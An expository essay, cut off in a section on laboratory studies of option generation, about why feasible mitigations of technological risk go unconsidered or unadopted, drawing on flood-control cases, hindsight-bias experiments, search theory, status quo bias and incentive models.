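# Neglected but Feasible Ways to Reduce Technological Risk

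## What it means for a mitigation to be feasible and neglected

A mitigation is a measure that makes a harmful event less likely or less severe. Levees, evacuation plans and pressure valves are mitigations, and so is a filter that stops an artificial intelligence (AI) model from answering certain questions. People who study disasters, industrial accidents and, more recently, AI repeatedly find mitigations that existed, at least on paper, before anyone was hurt, but that the people in charge had not used. In some cases those people had never thought of the measure, and in others it had been described in a memo years earlier. It takes care to tell these cases apart, because after a disaster almost any measure seems to have been obvious and cheap.

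*The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes five ways in which people depart from economists' model of rational choice under risk. One is solution neglect, the failure to consider all the promising solutions to a problem, which can mean missing the best one. The paper's first example is a survey of homeowners in 100-year floodplains, which have a 1% chance of flooding in any given year. Most of the homeowners thought only of technological fixes and left out insurance, warning systems and changes in land use.

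Their second example comes from Napa, California, where a flood in 1986 killed three people and destroyed 250 homes, according to FEMA, the US disaster agency. Congress had authorised a flood project there in 1965, and the US Army Corps of Engineers drew up conventional designs. The community rejected them in 1976, 1987 and 1995, according to a project history from the California Water Boards. A local coalition then spent two years on a "living river" plan, which removed levees and restored more than 650 acres of tidal wetland to absorb floodwater. Berger and colleagues say the Corps had ignored the wetlands, and that the option was considered only because it had a vocal advocate.

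The third example is the Pontine Marshes, a plain of 980 square kilometres south of Rome that was malarial until the twentieth century. Berger and colleagues write that nobody considered anything except canals in the 700 years between the first medieval attempts to settle the plain and Mussolini's drainage scheme of the 1930s.

They suggest three causes for such blind spots, which models of search and incentives make more precise: a preference for the status quo, the political capital that builds up behind an existing policy, and decision makers' limited time and attention. They acknowledge that they argue from "logic and anecdotes", so the anecdotes are worth checking, and the Pontine one holds up least well.

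### Feasible at the time

*The Pontine Marshes* (Sevink, de Haas and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the drainage history of the plain from soil cores, excavations and earlier studies. It points out that there were no suitable hydraulic techniques for draining the plain before the 1930s, which most historians of the marshes overlook. Other regions had relevant methods. The Dutch drained land with windmills from the sixteenth century. Engineers in Tuscany's Grosseto plain used colmatage from the later eighteenth century, letting muddy river water settle so that the silt gradually raised the ground. The Veneto used steam pumps from the later nineteenth century.

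Of these methods, colmatage looks unpromising south of Rome because it needs silt, and Sevink and colleagues stress that rivers carry unusually little sediment into this plain. Steam pumping looks more promising. In 1885 an engineering journal published Guppy's *Pumping-Machinery for Draining a Portion of the Marshes near Fondi, Southern Italy*, which concerns the next basin to the east. On that evidence, solution neglect may account for only about the last 50 of the 700 years, and even for those years we would want to know who had considered pumps and what they expected them to cost.

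Berger and colleagues favour a system of treatment wetlands for the plain, although one of them also worked for the project that designed it. This alternative also cannot be the solution everybody missed in 1500, because it would clean up today's farm and industrial pollution. The popes were trying to solve malaria, which a marsh that filters fertiliser would not have done.

A mitigation is feasible, then, if people could have achieved it at the time with existing knowledge, money and authority. Each of those three can fail separately:

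- *Technical* feasibility asks whether anybody knew how to do the thing, and whether it would have worked in that place.
- *Economic* feasibility asks whether somebody could have paid. This is a weaker condition than being worth the money, which takes a cost-benefit test to settle.
- *Political* feasibility asks whether the people with the authority to act could have got the measure through: the votes, the legal powers, the consent of whoever could block it.

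In Napa, the money and the votes were hard to get. The coalition needed about $110 million in local funds on top of the federal contribution, and a sales-tax rise in California requires a two-thirds majority, which campaigners rarely win. According to the California Academy of Sciences, they won over even fiscal conservatives by arguing that a tax raising about $6 million a year would spare the community about $20 million a year in flood costs. The measure passed in 1998. The whole project's cost was later put at $900 million and rising, according to a case study from Duke University's Nicholas Institute. At $20 million a year, the avoided flood costs would take 45 years to cover that sum, ignoring interest and the benefits to wildlife and recreation. The living river was a good deal for Napa voters, who paid a fraction of the bill, but it is less clear whether it was for the federal and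 state taxpayers who helped pay the rest.

It is also unclear whether the same plan could have won two-thirds of the vote in 1976, before the floods of 1986, 1995 and 1997. Disasters often change what is politically feasible, and a measure that became possible only because of a flood could not have prevented that flood. Similarly, if a mitigation depends on something people first discovered while investigating an accident, nobody had neglected it before the accident.

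### Where a mitigation drops out

Whether an action is feasible does not depend on whether anyone is considering it. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) defines an option as a mental representation of an action that someone might decide on. The paper gives the example of a person who plans to see Rembrandt's *Night Watch* tomorrow without knowing that the museum will be closed. That person has an option that is not feasible. In solution neglect, an action is feasible but nobody has it as an option. The paper adds that idly imagining an action is not enough to make it an option, because the person has to treat it as something they might do.

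This suggests that a mitigation can fail at four points. The people in charge may never think of it. They may have access to the idea, through a trade journal or a junior engineer, but never consider it as an option. They may consider it and reject it. Or they may adopt it and carry it out badly, which is roughly Berger and colleagues' complaint about the clean-up of old copper workings in Montana's Clark Fork basin. The authorities and a mining company were spending more than $120 million there and had removed a dam that collected pollution, which could allow contaminants from upstream to flow further down.

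An *unconsidered* mitigation is one that the people able to adopt it never examined as an option. This includes ideas that never occurred to them and ideas that were around but that they never weighed. An *unadopted* mitigation is one that they knew of and rejected, postponed or let drop. A proposal that nobody answered can be hard to classify, but it is best counted as unadopted because somebody with authority received it and let it drop. A mitigation that was adopted but carried out badly is neither, and should be counted separately.

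Berger and colleagues do not distinguish between mitigations that nobody considered and those that were considered but not adopted. They define solution neglect as a failure to consider solutions, but their examples include the failure to improve the levees of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina. The levees already existed, so it is hard to believe that nobody had thought of improving them, and brainstorming would probably not have fixed whatever stopped the work. The distinction matters because an unconsidered mitigation requires somebody to search for it or speak up, as the Napa coalition did, while an unadopted one requires a change in the cost, the incentives, the evidence or the person who decides.

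Classifying a case requires knowing who knew of the measure, when they knew, what they thought it would cost, who could have acted, and what reason they gave for not acting. For the Napa wetlands, some of the answers are easy. The coalition had the idea by the late 1990s, and the Corps and the county's voters could act on it. It is less clear whether any Corps engineer had sketched a wetland scheme in 1976 and shelved it. Berger and colleagues say only that the Corps "ignored" the option, which could equally mean that nobody thought of it or that somebody dismissed it. Even a much-cited example can be hard to classify without the records.

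### Hindsight bias

The answers should come from documents written before the harm, because people who know the outcome are poor judges of how things looked beforehand. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), gave Israeli students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each description came with four possible outcomes, and the students estimated the probability of each. One group received no further information. Four other groups each read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had happened, so most of these students were told something false.

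In one run, students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while students who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome occurred rated it more likely than students who had read no outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. Those who had read of a British victory gave more weight to the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than those who had read of a Gurkha victory. People who read an accident report may similarly overestimate how clearly an ignored memo warned of the accident.

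Fischhoff then asked a second set of students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They could not do this, and the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points, not significantly less than before.

The size of the effect in this set-up is open to question. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations), and two failures. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. However, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review, reports the bias in many other experiments and in real-world settings, from clinical diagnosis to safety engineering. According to the review, warning people about the bias has no discernible effect,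 but helping them reconstruct what they could see at the time might reduce it.

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) reports the most telling experiment on neglected mitigations, which concerns a legal case. In it, 76 Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a fictional case in Duluth, where the city had a new drawbridge. Keeping a bridge operator on duty through the winter would cost $100,000 a year. Without one, ice or a loose boat might jam under the bridge and cause a flood, with damage of about $1 million. The instructions therefore told the students to hire the operator only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

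Some of the students heard this as a planning meeting, before the city had made its decision, and only 24% of them would have hired the operator. The others heard nearly identical testimony as a trial, after the city had decided against hiring an operator and a bakery had been flooded in the first winter. Of these, 57% concluded that the city should have hired one. An instruction from the judge to consider how events might have turned out differently had no measurable effect.

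The operator was a feasible mitigation that a city engineer had raised in a memorandum and the city had refused. In the fictional records, the river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the past 60 years, or about 8%, and a flood also required something to jam under the bridge. The refusal looks defensible on those numbers, and most people who were given them before any flood thought so. Kamin and Rachlinski note that these planners might be wrong, rather than the people who judged the refusal after a flood, since people may underestimate the risk of something that has not happened yet. A trial also invites blame in a way that a meeting does not, which may have widened the gap between the two groups.

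The outcome still has some value as evidence. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, faults the courts for failing to consider systematically what an outcome can reveal about the odds beforehand. Suppose someone thinks an annual flood risk of 5% and one of 15% are equally likely, both popular answers among Kamin and Rachlinski's students. After a flood in the first winter, that person should favour 15% by three to one. The flood is legitimate evidence of how dangerous the bridge was, but it doesn't show what the city could have known when it drew up the budget, and a charge of neglect depends on what the city could have known.

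### Selection on the outcome

The choice of cases can still mislead an investigator who avoids hindsight bias entirely and reads only documents from before the accident. Picking cases because harm occurred, known as selection on the outcome, leaves out cases where the same omission did no damage or the warning was false.

In a hypothetical industry of 1,000 chemical plants, an engineer at every plant proposes a new $100,000 valve. Managers at 100 plants install it and managers at 900 refuse. Over the next ten years, 9 of the 900 plants without the valve explode, and none of the 100 with it do. An explosion followed 1% of the refusals. But an investigator who opens the nine accident files finds a written warning and a refusal in each, which looks damning because nobody opens the files of the 891 plants that refused and did not explode.

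The clean record of the 100 plants with the valve also proves little. Even if the valve did nothing, a group of that size would get through the decade without an explosion about 37% of the time. If the valve works perfectly, whether the managers were right to refuse it still depends on costs that are not in the nine files. Fitting it at the 900 plants would have cost $90 million. If each explosion does $5 million of damage, including harm to neighbours, the nine explosions cost $45 million and the managers were right on the whole to refuse. If each does $50 million of damage, the total is $450 million and they were badly wrong.

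### The claim to test

The claim at issue is that people in charge of risky technologies often leave a feasible mitigation unexamined or unused until someone has been harmed, and that a deliberate search could find such measures earlier, including measures against the risks of AI. To show that this happens often, we need to know the total number of relevant cases, which collections of disasters rarely include. We also need to specify when a mitigation was feasible. Rejecting a mitigation counts as neglect only if it was a poor decision given the information available at the time, because people also reject mitigations for good reasons, such as when the measure would not work, would create a new danger, or would use money that could do more good elsewhere.

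The last of these is easy to forget, and Berger and colleagues give an example. In the 1970s, chemical waste seeped into homes at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. After a public outcry, the federal government relocated the residents and spent enormous sums cleaning up toxic sites. Berger and colleagues say that there is no conclusive evidence that the waste caused lasting harm to the residents' health, and that the same money could have reduced risk much more elsewhere.

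## Theories of why available mitigations go unused

People may leave a useful safety measure unused because they stopped looking before they found it, were focused on something else, or had little to gain from adopting it, and the remedy depends on the cause. Andrews notes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that a failure to foresee a technology's harms can look like a moral lapse, although competence or incentives could equally explain it.

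### Limited search

*Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's Nobel lecture (1978), argues that people usually have to search for their options, whereas the textbook model of rational choice assumes they already know them all. A theory of choice therefore needs a theory of search, according to Simon. In his theory, which he called *satisficing*, people form an aspiration, meaning an idea of how good an option they should be able to find, and take the first option that meets it. Aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce.

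On this account, the managers of a plant that has gone ten years without an explosion may not be looking for better valves, because the existing ones seem good enough. After an explosion, they realize they were wrong and start looking again, and the valve they find may already have been available for years.

People's jobs also affect what they notice. Simon and a colleague examined how executives understood the same business case. Those from sales and accounting mostly thought the company had a sales problem, while those from manufacturing saw a problem of internal organisation. The Army Corps of Engineers may have proposed conventional flood works at Napa for a similar reason.

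The economist George Stigler offered a more conventional theory of search in 1961, using the example of shopping for a used car. A rational buyer keeps visiting dealers until another visit would cost more than it is likely to save. Simon had worked out much the same mathematics in 1956 for someone selling a house, but doubted that people could use it, because they would have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complicated for them.

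Stigler's rule is still a useful benchmark, because it shows how many options even a perfectly rational searcher would leave unexamined. Suppose that the value of each option is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (useless) and 1 (ideal). The best of *n* options is then worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, which is 0.5 for one option and about 0.86 for six. Examining one more adds

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}-\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

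If the effort of finding and assessing each option counts as a loss of 0.02, the sixth option is worth the effort because it adds 1/42, or about 0.024. The seventh adds only 1/56, or about 0.018, so the searcher stops at six.

This searcher has made no mistake but will often miss the best option. If 20 options were feasible, the best one would be outside the six 70% of the time. An accident investigator who later listed all 20 would therefore find a better measure that nobody had considered in 70% of cases, even if everyone had searched as much as they should. So finding an unconsidered mitigation after an accident is weak evidence that anybody searched too little.

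A searcher who bears all the search costs but only a tenth of the consequences would stop after one option. The first option is worth 0.05 to them on average, and the second would add less than 0.017, which is less than the cost of examining it. For everyone affected, taken together, examining six options would be worth about 0.74 after search costs, compared with 0.48 for examining one. People can miss a measure because they had little reason to look for it, so limited search and bad incentives are harder to separate than they appear.

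The model also connects Stigler's rule to Simon's. A searcher who can stop at any time does best by accepting the first option worth at least 0.8, because at that threshold the expected gain from another look, (1 − 0.8)²/2, equals the search cost of 0.02. This rule is satisficing, with an aspiration level of 0.8. For the person with a tenth of the stakes, the best aspiration level is only about 0.37.

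However, these numbers depend heavily on the assumption that no option is worth more than 1. If values instead follow an exponential distribution with the same average of 0.5, so that most options are poor and a few are excellent, the *n*th option adds 0.5/*n* and it is worth examining about 24 options rather than six. Safety measures could plausibly follow this pattern, with a few that remove most of the danger. Searchers rarely know in advance which distribution they face, and this is a good reason to take Simon's objection seriously.

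### Attention and agendas

A government or company can also fail to act on measures that someone inside it has already found. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) starts from the premise that limited attention and resources allow only some problems to reach policymakers' agendas. Problems that don't reach the agenda are left as they are.

People also tend to keep existing arrangements even when they consider the alternatives. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave hypothetical decisions to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. In one, students chose how a highway safety commission should divide its research budget between safer cars and safer roads. When none of the four options was identified as the current split, 18% chose to give 70% of the money to cars. When that was the current split, 52% chose it, and when a different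 split was current, 16% did.

Some of these groups had fewer than 40 students, and the effect was smaller for other answers. For example, the share choosing an even split rose only from 21% to 32% when it was the current policy. Across all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that being the status quo added about 17 percentage points to the share choosing an option that almost nobody would otherwise have chosen, and less for popular options. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the questions with more than 600 Americans and found the bias in three, including the one about the safety budget, but not in one about the colour of a car.

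The same pattern appeared in real decisions about health insurance at Harvard. In 1986, about 10% of new enrollees chose the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 31% of people who had enrolled earlier. Only 3.6% of all enrollees changed plans the following year. Some may have stayed for a good reason, since changing plans could mean changing doctors.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser group the possible explanations into three kinds: rational ones, such as the cost of switching or of redoing an analysis; misperceptions, such as giving losses more weight than equal gains; and psychological commitment to past choices. The rational explanations may apply even to the safety budget, because a student could reasonably assume that the commission had chosen its current split for a reason.

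They illustrate commitment with a classroom exercise about launching a new product. Some students decided for themselves whether to launch, and over 90% chose to. Others read that a different management group had launched it. After reading of poor first-year results, about 60% of the first group wanted to continue investing, compared with only about 35% of the second. This suggests that a new manager may adopt a safety measure that their predecessor repeatedly rejected, even without new information about it.

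All these experiments listed the alternatives for participants, so they mainly help to explain unadopted mitigations. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expect the bias to be stronger outside the laboratory, partly because people may not notice that they have a decision to make. That would also help to explain unconsidered mitigations, but their experiments could not test it.

#### Policy windows

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon proposed an influential theory of how ideas reach a government's agenda. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe it as three separate streams: problems competing for attention, ideas and solutions developed inside and outside government, and political conditions. Occasionally a policy window opens, giving people a brief opportunity to bring the three together. Policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for people who put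 their own time and resources into promoting a solution, use the window to connect their solution to a problem that policymakers now care about.

Napa fits this theory well, since the coalition had a plan ready and the vote came a year after a flood. The theory implies that after a disaster, governments often adopt measures that somebody had already prepared, and these may not be the ones that would have prevented the disaster.

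But almost any successful policy can seem in retrospect to have had a window. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge criticism that researchers have applied the theory without rigour and have not defined or measured its main concepts consistently. For a fair test, researchers would have to identify windows before they knew which policies passed.

#### Incubation and the normalization of deviance

Warnings can also go unnoticed because they don't fit what people believe. The British sociologist Barry Turner argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that a disaster usually has an incubation period, in which events that contradict accepted beliefs about a hazard build up over months or years. People misread these events or don't notice them, sometimes because each person or organisation has only part of the information. After the disaster, they revise both their beliefs and their precautions.

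The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, the normalization of deviance, in a study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. People break a rule or accept a fault, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually come to regard it as normal.

Treating past success as evidence of safety is reasonable up to a point. Suppose an engineer thinks a practice is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 10% risk of catastrophe each time it is used. After ten uses without a catastrophe, the engineer should be about 72% confident that the risk is 1%. But it is a mistake to count only the absence of catastrophe, because damage to a part that shouldn't be damaged at all is evidence of danger even when everyone gets home safely.

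Both theories come mainly from studying disasters, so they may be biased by selection on the outcome. Incubation may be a sign of coming disaster or just an ordinary feature of complicated organisations.

### Incentives

Incentives can explain why people leave a measure unused even after they have found, understood and discussed it. Much of the harm from a risky technology is an external cost, which falls on people other than the decision-maker. Berger and colleagues call the tendency to ignore such risks external risk neglect. They give the example of towns around St. Louis that build levees against the Missouri and Mississippi rivers. Each levee pushes floodwater onto neighbouring towns, which then build levees too, and the region ends up with more levees than the towns would choose if they decided together.

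The usual remedies are bargaining, lawsuits and regulation, and Berger and colleagues explain why each works poorly against risk. An increase in risk is hard to see and to trace to its source. Often many people cause it and many suffer from it, which makes a bargain or a lawsuit expensive to organise. The people who suffer may live in another jurisdiction or not have been born yet, in which case they can't vote for the politicians who write the rules.

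Competition can stop a company from adopting even a measure that would pay for itself. In a hypothetical example, two rival chemical companies can each fit a $1 million valve, which each expects to save it $1.5 million in accident losses. The valve slows production, so a company that fits it alone also loses $2 million in profit to its rival. If both fit the valve, each gains $0.5 million. If only one does, it loses $1.5 million and the other gains $2 million. Each company is better off without the valve whatever the other does, so neither fits it.

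If the disadvantage of moving first is the obstacle, both companies would likely refuse to install the valve voluntarily but welcome a regulation requiring every company to install it. That disadvantage would shrink or reverse if customers could see which plant was safer and would pay more for its products.

Successful prevention is also hard to see, because when a measure works, nothing happens. People may then conclude that there was never much danger, which is known as the *preparedness paradox*. A common example is the Year 2000 problem. Programmers corrected software that stored years as two digits, little went wrong when the date changed, and some people later called the work an overreaction. We would expect the same outcome whether the work succeeded or was mostly unnecessary, so deciding between the two requires a comparison with similar systems that nobody fixed.

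Officials get little credit for prevention and are unlikely to suffer for neglecting it. An official who serves a single four-year term has a 96% chance of leaving office before a flood with a 1% annual probability occurs.

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, show that governments can spend too little on preventing disasters even if voters are fully rational rather than short-sighted. In their mathematical model, voters don't know politicians' motives. They are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates and would punish them for spending more. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, cite the model among studies in which voters expect prevention money to go on corruption or waste.

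Such distrust can be rational, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 20% of politicians are corrupt and always propose a big levee project to reward their friends in construction. The other 80% are honest and propose one only when the town needs it, which is 20% of the time. Any given proposal then has a 56% chance of coming from a corrupt politician. But if voters remove everyone who proposes a levee, honest politicians who want to keep their jobs will stop proposing them, even when the town needs one.

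Researchers disagree about whether voters reward prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, find that voters reward spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, while Gilens and colleagues find majority support for prevention in surveys. If officials wrongly believe that voters dislike prevention, a good opinion poll might do more than a new law to get mitigations adopted.

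### What harm changes

The three kinds of explanation make different predictions about what would help before an accident, and about why people act after one.

| Explanation | Did the people in charge know of the measure? | What should help beforehand | What harm changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited search | Usually not | Prompts, outside advice, cheaper ways to search | Information: existing precautions turn out not to be good enough |
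| Attention and agendas | Often somebody did, but it was not up for decision | Scheduled reviews, an advocate with a plan ready | Attention: the problem reaches the agenda |
| Incentives | Usually | Liability, rules that bind competitors, money | Blame: doing nothing becomes costly for whoever decides |

These predictions are less clear-cut in practice. People with little at stake search less, so bad incentives may still explain why nobody considered a measure. In that case, a single prompt might help once, but liability would keep people searching. Conversely, managers who adopt a measure after an engineer suggests it in writing may have learned something, or may have realised that the letter would look bad in court if they ignored it.

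Accidents elsewhere make these explanations easier to separate. When a plant explodes in another country, managers elsewhere can learn as much as its owners do about a valve that could have prevented the explosion, but nobody blames them for it. If they then fit the valve, they probably lacked information before. If they wait until one of their own plants explodes, a lack of information is a poor explanation, although attention and blame could both still explain the delay. A near miss known only to insiders is a similar test, because it provides information with little public blame.

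An accident may justify only a small change in the estimated risk. In Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge case, the threshold for hiring an operator was a 10% annual chance of a preventable flood. One more dangerous year would change the river's record from 5 dangerous years in 60 to 6 in 61, raising the estimate from 8.3% to 9.8%. This is still below the threshold, even assuming that every dangerous year leads to a flood. A city that hired an operator after one flood would probably be responding to something besides the updated odds. For a new technology with no track record, a single accident can reasonably change the estimate much more.

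Harm can also give people the power to act. Andrews points out that people who sue for negligence typically need evidence of harm, and that legislators and regulators often want it too. A regulator who knows about a measure and wants to require it may therefore have to wait for an injury. A law that allowed action on evidence of risk might fix this where prompting or fining the regulator would not.

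### When waiting is rational

Waiting has some advantages. Andrews notes that reactive remedies are based on evidence and are less likely to waste resources on insignificant concerns. People may not know which of a new technology's many imaginable harms will turn out to be real, and guarding against all of them would be very expensive.

Waiting to control a technology can make it harder to control. Parson, Lempert and colleagues (2019), in *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*, summarise this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma after the technology scholar David Collingridge. Early on, people know too little about a technology's effects to control it well, because the effects depend on how people end up using it. Later they know more but have less power to control it, because the development that revealed the effects has also created political interests in letting the technology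 expand.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new product is dangerous. If it is, it will do $20 million of harm in the first year, which will prove the danger, and another $80 million afterwards unless the company adds a safety measure. Adding the measure now costs $10 million. Waiting a year and adding it only if the product proves dangerous has an expected cost of $6 million, which is 20% of $30 million ($20 million in harm plus $10 million for the measure), so waiting is better. But if redesigning a product already in wide use would cost $40 million, the expected cost of waiting rises to $12 million and it is better to act now.

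If the first year's harm falls entirely on the company's customers, and regulators will force the company to add the measure once the danger is proven, then waiting costs the company 20% of $40 million, or $8 million. It will wait, even though acting now is better overall. A company that is sincerely uncertain about a danger can still delay too long when other people suffer the harm that would prove it.

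Parson and colleagues think the dilemma is a persistent tension rather than proof that early control is impossible, partly because a technology's characteristics can favour particular uses. For example, they describe machine learning systems that needed large sets of labelled data. This need steered many commercial applications towards fields where such data existed, such as health and criminal justice, with little advance thought about how harmful mistakes would be there. Since the need for data was known, people could probably have predicted at least some of this.

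Managers can also learn without waiting for serious harm, such as through the early observation and testing that Andrews recommends. We can therefore use the records of a case to tell rational waiting from neglect. Managers who have a good reason to wait should be able to say what they expect to learn and when, and should be keeping the measure ready in the meantime.

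## Laboratory experiments on the options people miss

People who manage a real risk rarely write down every measure they considered, so it is hard to prove that they missed one. Experimenters can instead give many people the same problem, ask each for every solution they can think of, and check which solutions each person missed that others found. In most of the experiments below, people had to come up with the options themselves, unlike in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's status quo experiments, which gave them a list.

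### How much of the list people find

In the early 1980s, psychologists at the University of Oklahoma ran 18 experiments for the US Navy's research office on how people think of possible actions and their outcomes. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) summarises the results. The psychologists' most frequently used problem was a shortage of parking at the university. Students imagined they were student representatives on the parking committee and wrote down every action that came to mind, with no time limit.

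To score the answers, the researchers pooled all the ideas and arranged them in a tree. Its limbs were broad strategies, such as getting more spaces without building anything, and its branches were the main ways to carry out each strategy, such as making the spaces narrower. Other people rated how good the actions were. The researchers scored each student by adding up the ratings of the actions the student had found, starting with the best, and compared this score with the same sum for the whole tree. They also scored the limbs alone, so that a student could not get a high mark for breadth by listing ten places to build a car park.

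The average student listed 11.2 actions, but only two or three were rated above 45 out of 100. The pooled tree had 25 such actions. Nearly two-thirds of the students thought of a high-rise car park, which the student newspaper was covering at the time. Only 7% thought of the highest-rated action, improving the trolley and transit systems.

How much a student lost by missing so many actions depends on whether the university could combine them. The ratings of the ten best actions add up to 616, so a student who found only the high-rise car park, rated 77.5, would have 13% of the total. If the university could afford only one action, the same student's list would be worth 77.5 out of a possible 100. Safety measures usually fall between these two cases, because several can work together but they compete for the same budget. The ratings are opinions, since nobody tried the actions.

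In a follow-up experiment, one group of students could earn up to $1 for each action, depending on its quality, and another earned about 50 cents for each action regardless of quality. Neither group did significantly better than a group with no bonus, and all three typically found two or three good actions. This is some evidence against the theory that people miss options because they have too little at stake. But a dollar is a small stake, and students in a laboratory can only search their own memories, whereas a company facing a billion-dollar liability can hire consultants, visit other plants and run tests.

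The students also had little idea how much they had missed. When they finished, the researchers asked how many good actions remained. The median answers were between 2.5 and 3, but the true number was more than 20. Gettys suggests that people can't retrieve the missing actions from memory, and for the same reason can't tell that they are missing. If so, even a searcher who follows Stigler's rule will stop too early, because they will underestimate what more searching could find.

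Most of the students seem to have known enough to do better. In another experiment, the researchers waited until students said they had run out of ideas and then gave them hints. Students given a general strategy added 3.4 branches to the 8.2 they already had. Students given a specific example of the same strategy, such as painting the lines closer together, added only 1.3 to their 7.2. They mostly embellished the example and missed the principle behind it. An engineer who hears about a new valve at another plant may similarly copy the valve without asking what else the same idea could protect. Even with the general hints, students came up with fewer than 12 of the 40 branches in the tree.

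Committees make many decisions about risk, and they may not search much better than individuals. In one Oklahoma study, people saw which courses a student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be majoring in. One person's list had a 34% chance of including the right subject. Groups of four who worked together reached 43%, but pooling the lists of four people who had worked alone would have reached 54%. On the parking problem, pairs who talked did not do significantly better than one person. However, a company can form a committee of specialists who each know a different part of a plant, so talking could help more there. It could also do more harm if junior staff are afraid to contradict their managers.

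### Expertise and ability

Students might miss good options because they know little about managing a car park. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) therefore gave people a problem they knew well. Twelve graduate students in experimental psychology listed ways for their own department to maintain a supply of talented and motivated graduate students. The students typically spent about 90 minutes on this and then had at least a week to think of more.

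After the researchers removed duplicates, the students had an average of 26 actions each, ranging from 11 to 63. The pool contained 180 actions, so the average student had found 14% of it. This share is low partly because of how the pool was made. The twelve lists had about 312 entries in total (12 × 26), so fewer than two students, on average, thought of each action. Another twelve students would have enlarged the pool and lowered everyone's share, although nobody would have done any worse. The pool also included some actions of doubtful value, such as letting students choose their office mates.

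The tree gives a better picture because it separates new strategies from new details. For example, offering a writing seminar was a "twig" on a branch about improving the curriculum, which belonged to a limb about educating students and faculty. Each branch took the rating of its best twig, and each limb took the rating of its best branch. By this measure, the graduate students did very well. All twelve had ideas on at least four of the five limbs, and ten thought of the highest-rated action, giving students more money. The best of them scored almost as high as the whole pool.

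The graduate students may have done well because they knew the department or because they were good at this kind of thinking. Engelmann and Gettys could not give undergraduates the same problem for comparison, because they didn't know enough about the department to attempt it. Instead, they asked the graduate students and twelve undergraduates how a penniless Canadian student could get by in Oklahoma without permission to work, a problem on which neither group was expert. The graduate students did better, averaging 5.0 of the six limbs compared with the undergraduates' 3.2. They also scored nearly twice as high on a test of *divergent thinking*, which asks for as many uses as possible for common objects.

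Engelmann and Gettys suspect that divergent thinking explains the results of both experiments, but they conclude that the effect of expertise is still unsettled. Isolating it would require comparing experts and non-experts of equal ability. The graduate students had also spent hours listing actions in the first experiment, and this practice could have helped them in the second.

Other experts did no better than students at a related task, listing possible explanations. Gettys reports that car mechanics listed about as many possible faults as non-mechanics did. University advisers, whose job was to know the courses for each degree, listed the right major 51% of the time, and students 48%. If these results apply to safety, a company that consults only experienced staff may still miss many possibilities.

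### Whether the missed options are any good

Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, report five studies of important decisions in people's own lives. The first tested whether people mostly miss bad options. When the full set of promising alternatives was not obvious, people identified fewer than half of their alternatives, and the ones they overlooked were on average as good as the ones they found.

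If someone finds 8 out of 20 options, and good options are as likely to be found as bad ones, they have a 60% chance of missing the best one. As with Stigler's rule, how much value they lose depends on how the options' values are distributed. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 8 averages about 0.89 and the best of 20 about 0.95. If the values follow an exponential distribution, the best of 8 is worth about a quarter less on average than the best of 20. Siebert and Keeney's result is about averages, however, so people could still be better at finding the few excellent options than the rest.

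In the other four studies, people came up with more and better alternatives when they were prompted with their objectives, meaning what they wanted the decision to achieve. A plant manager could similarly look for measures to prevent a leak, and separately for measures to protect people after one.

This method depends on having the right objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite evidence that firms often use too few criteria when they evaluate strategic options. If a company's objectives don't include its neighbours' safety, prompting it with its objectives is unlikely to produce an evacuation plan. This problem is easy to overlook in personal decisions, because the person deciding usually cares about the consequences.

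### What comes to mind first

People may not think of a good option because it has rarely been useful before. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that people first think of a few options that have generally worked well, and only then consider which of these suits the situation. They tested this theory in nine experiments with 3,972 US residents.

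In the first experiment, people imagined they had just had dental surgery and couldn't eat food that was moist, contained seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose something to cook for dinner. They then listed every dish that had come to mind, including those they had quickly rejected, and rated how much they generally liked each one and how well it suited that evening.

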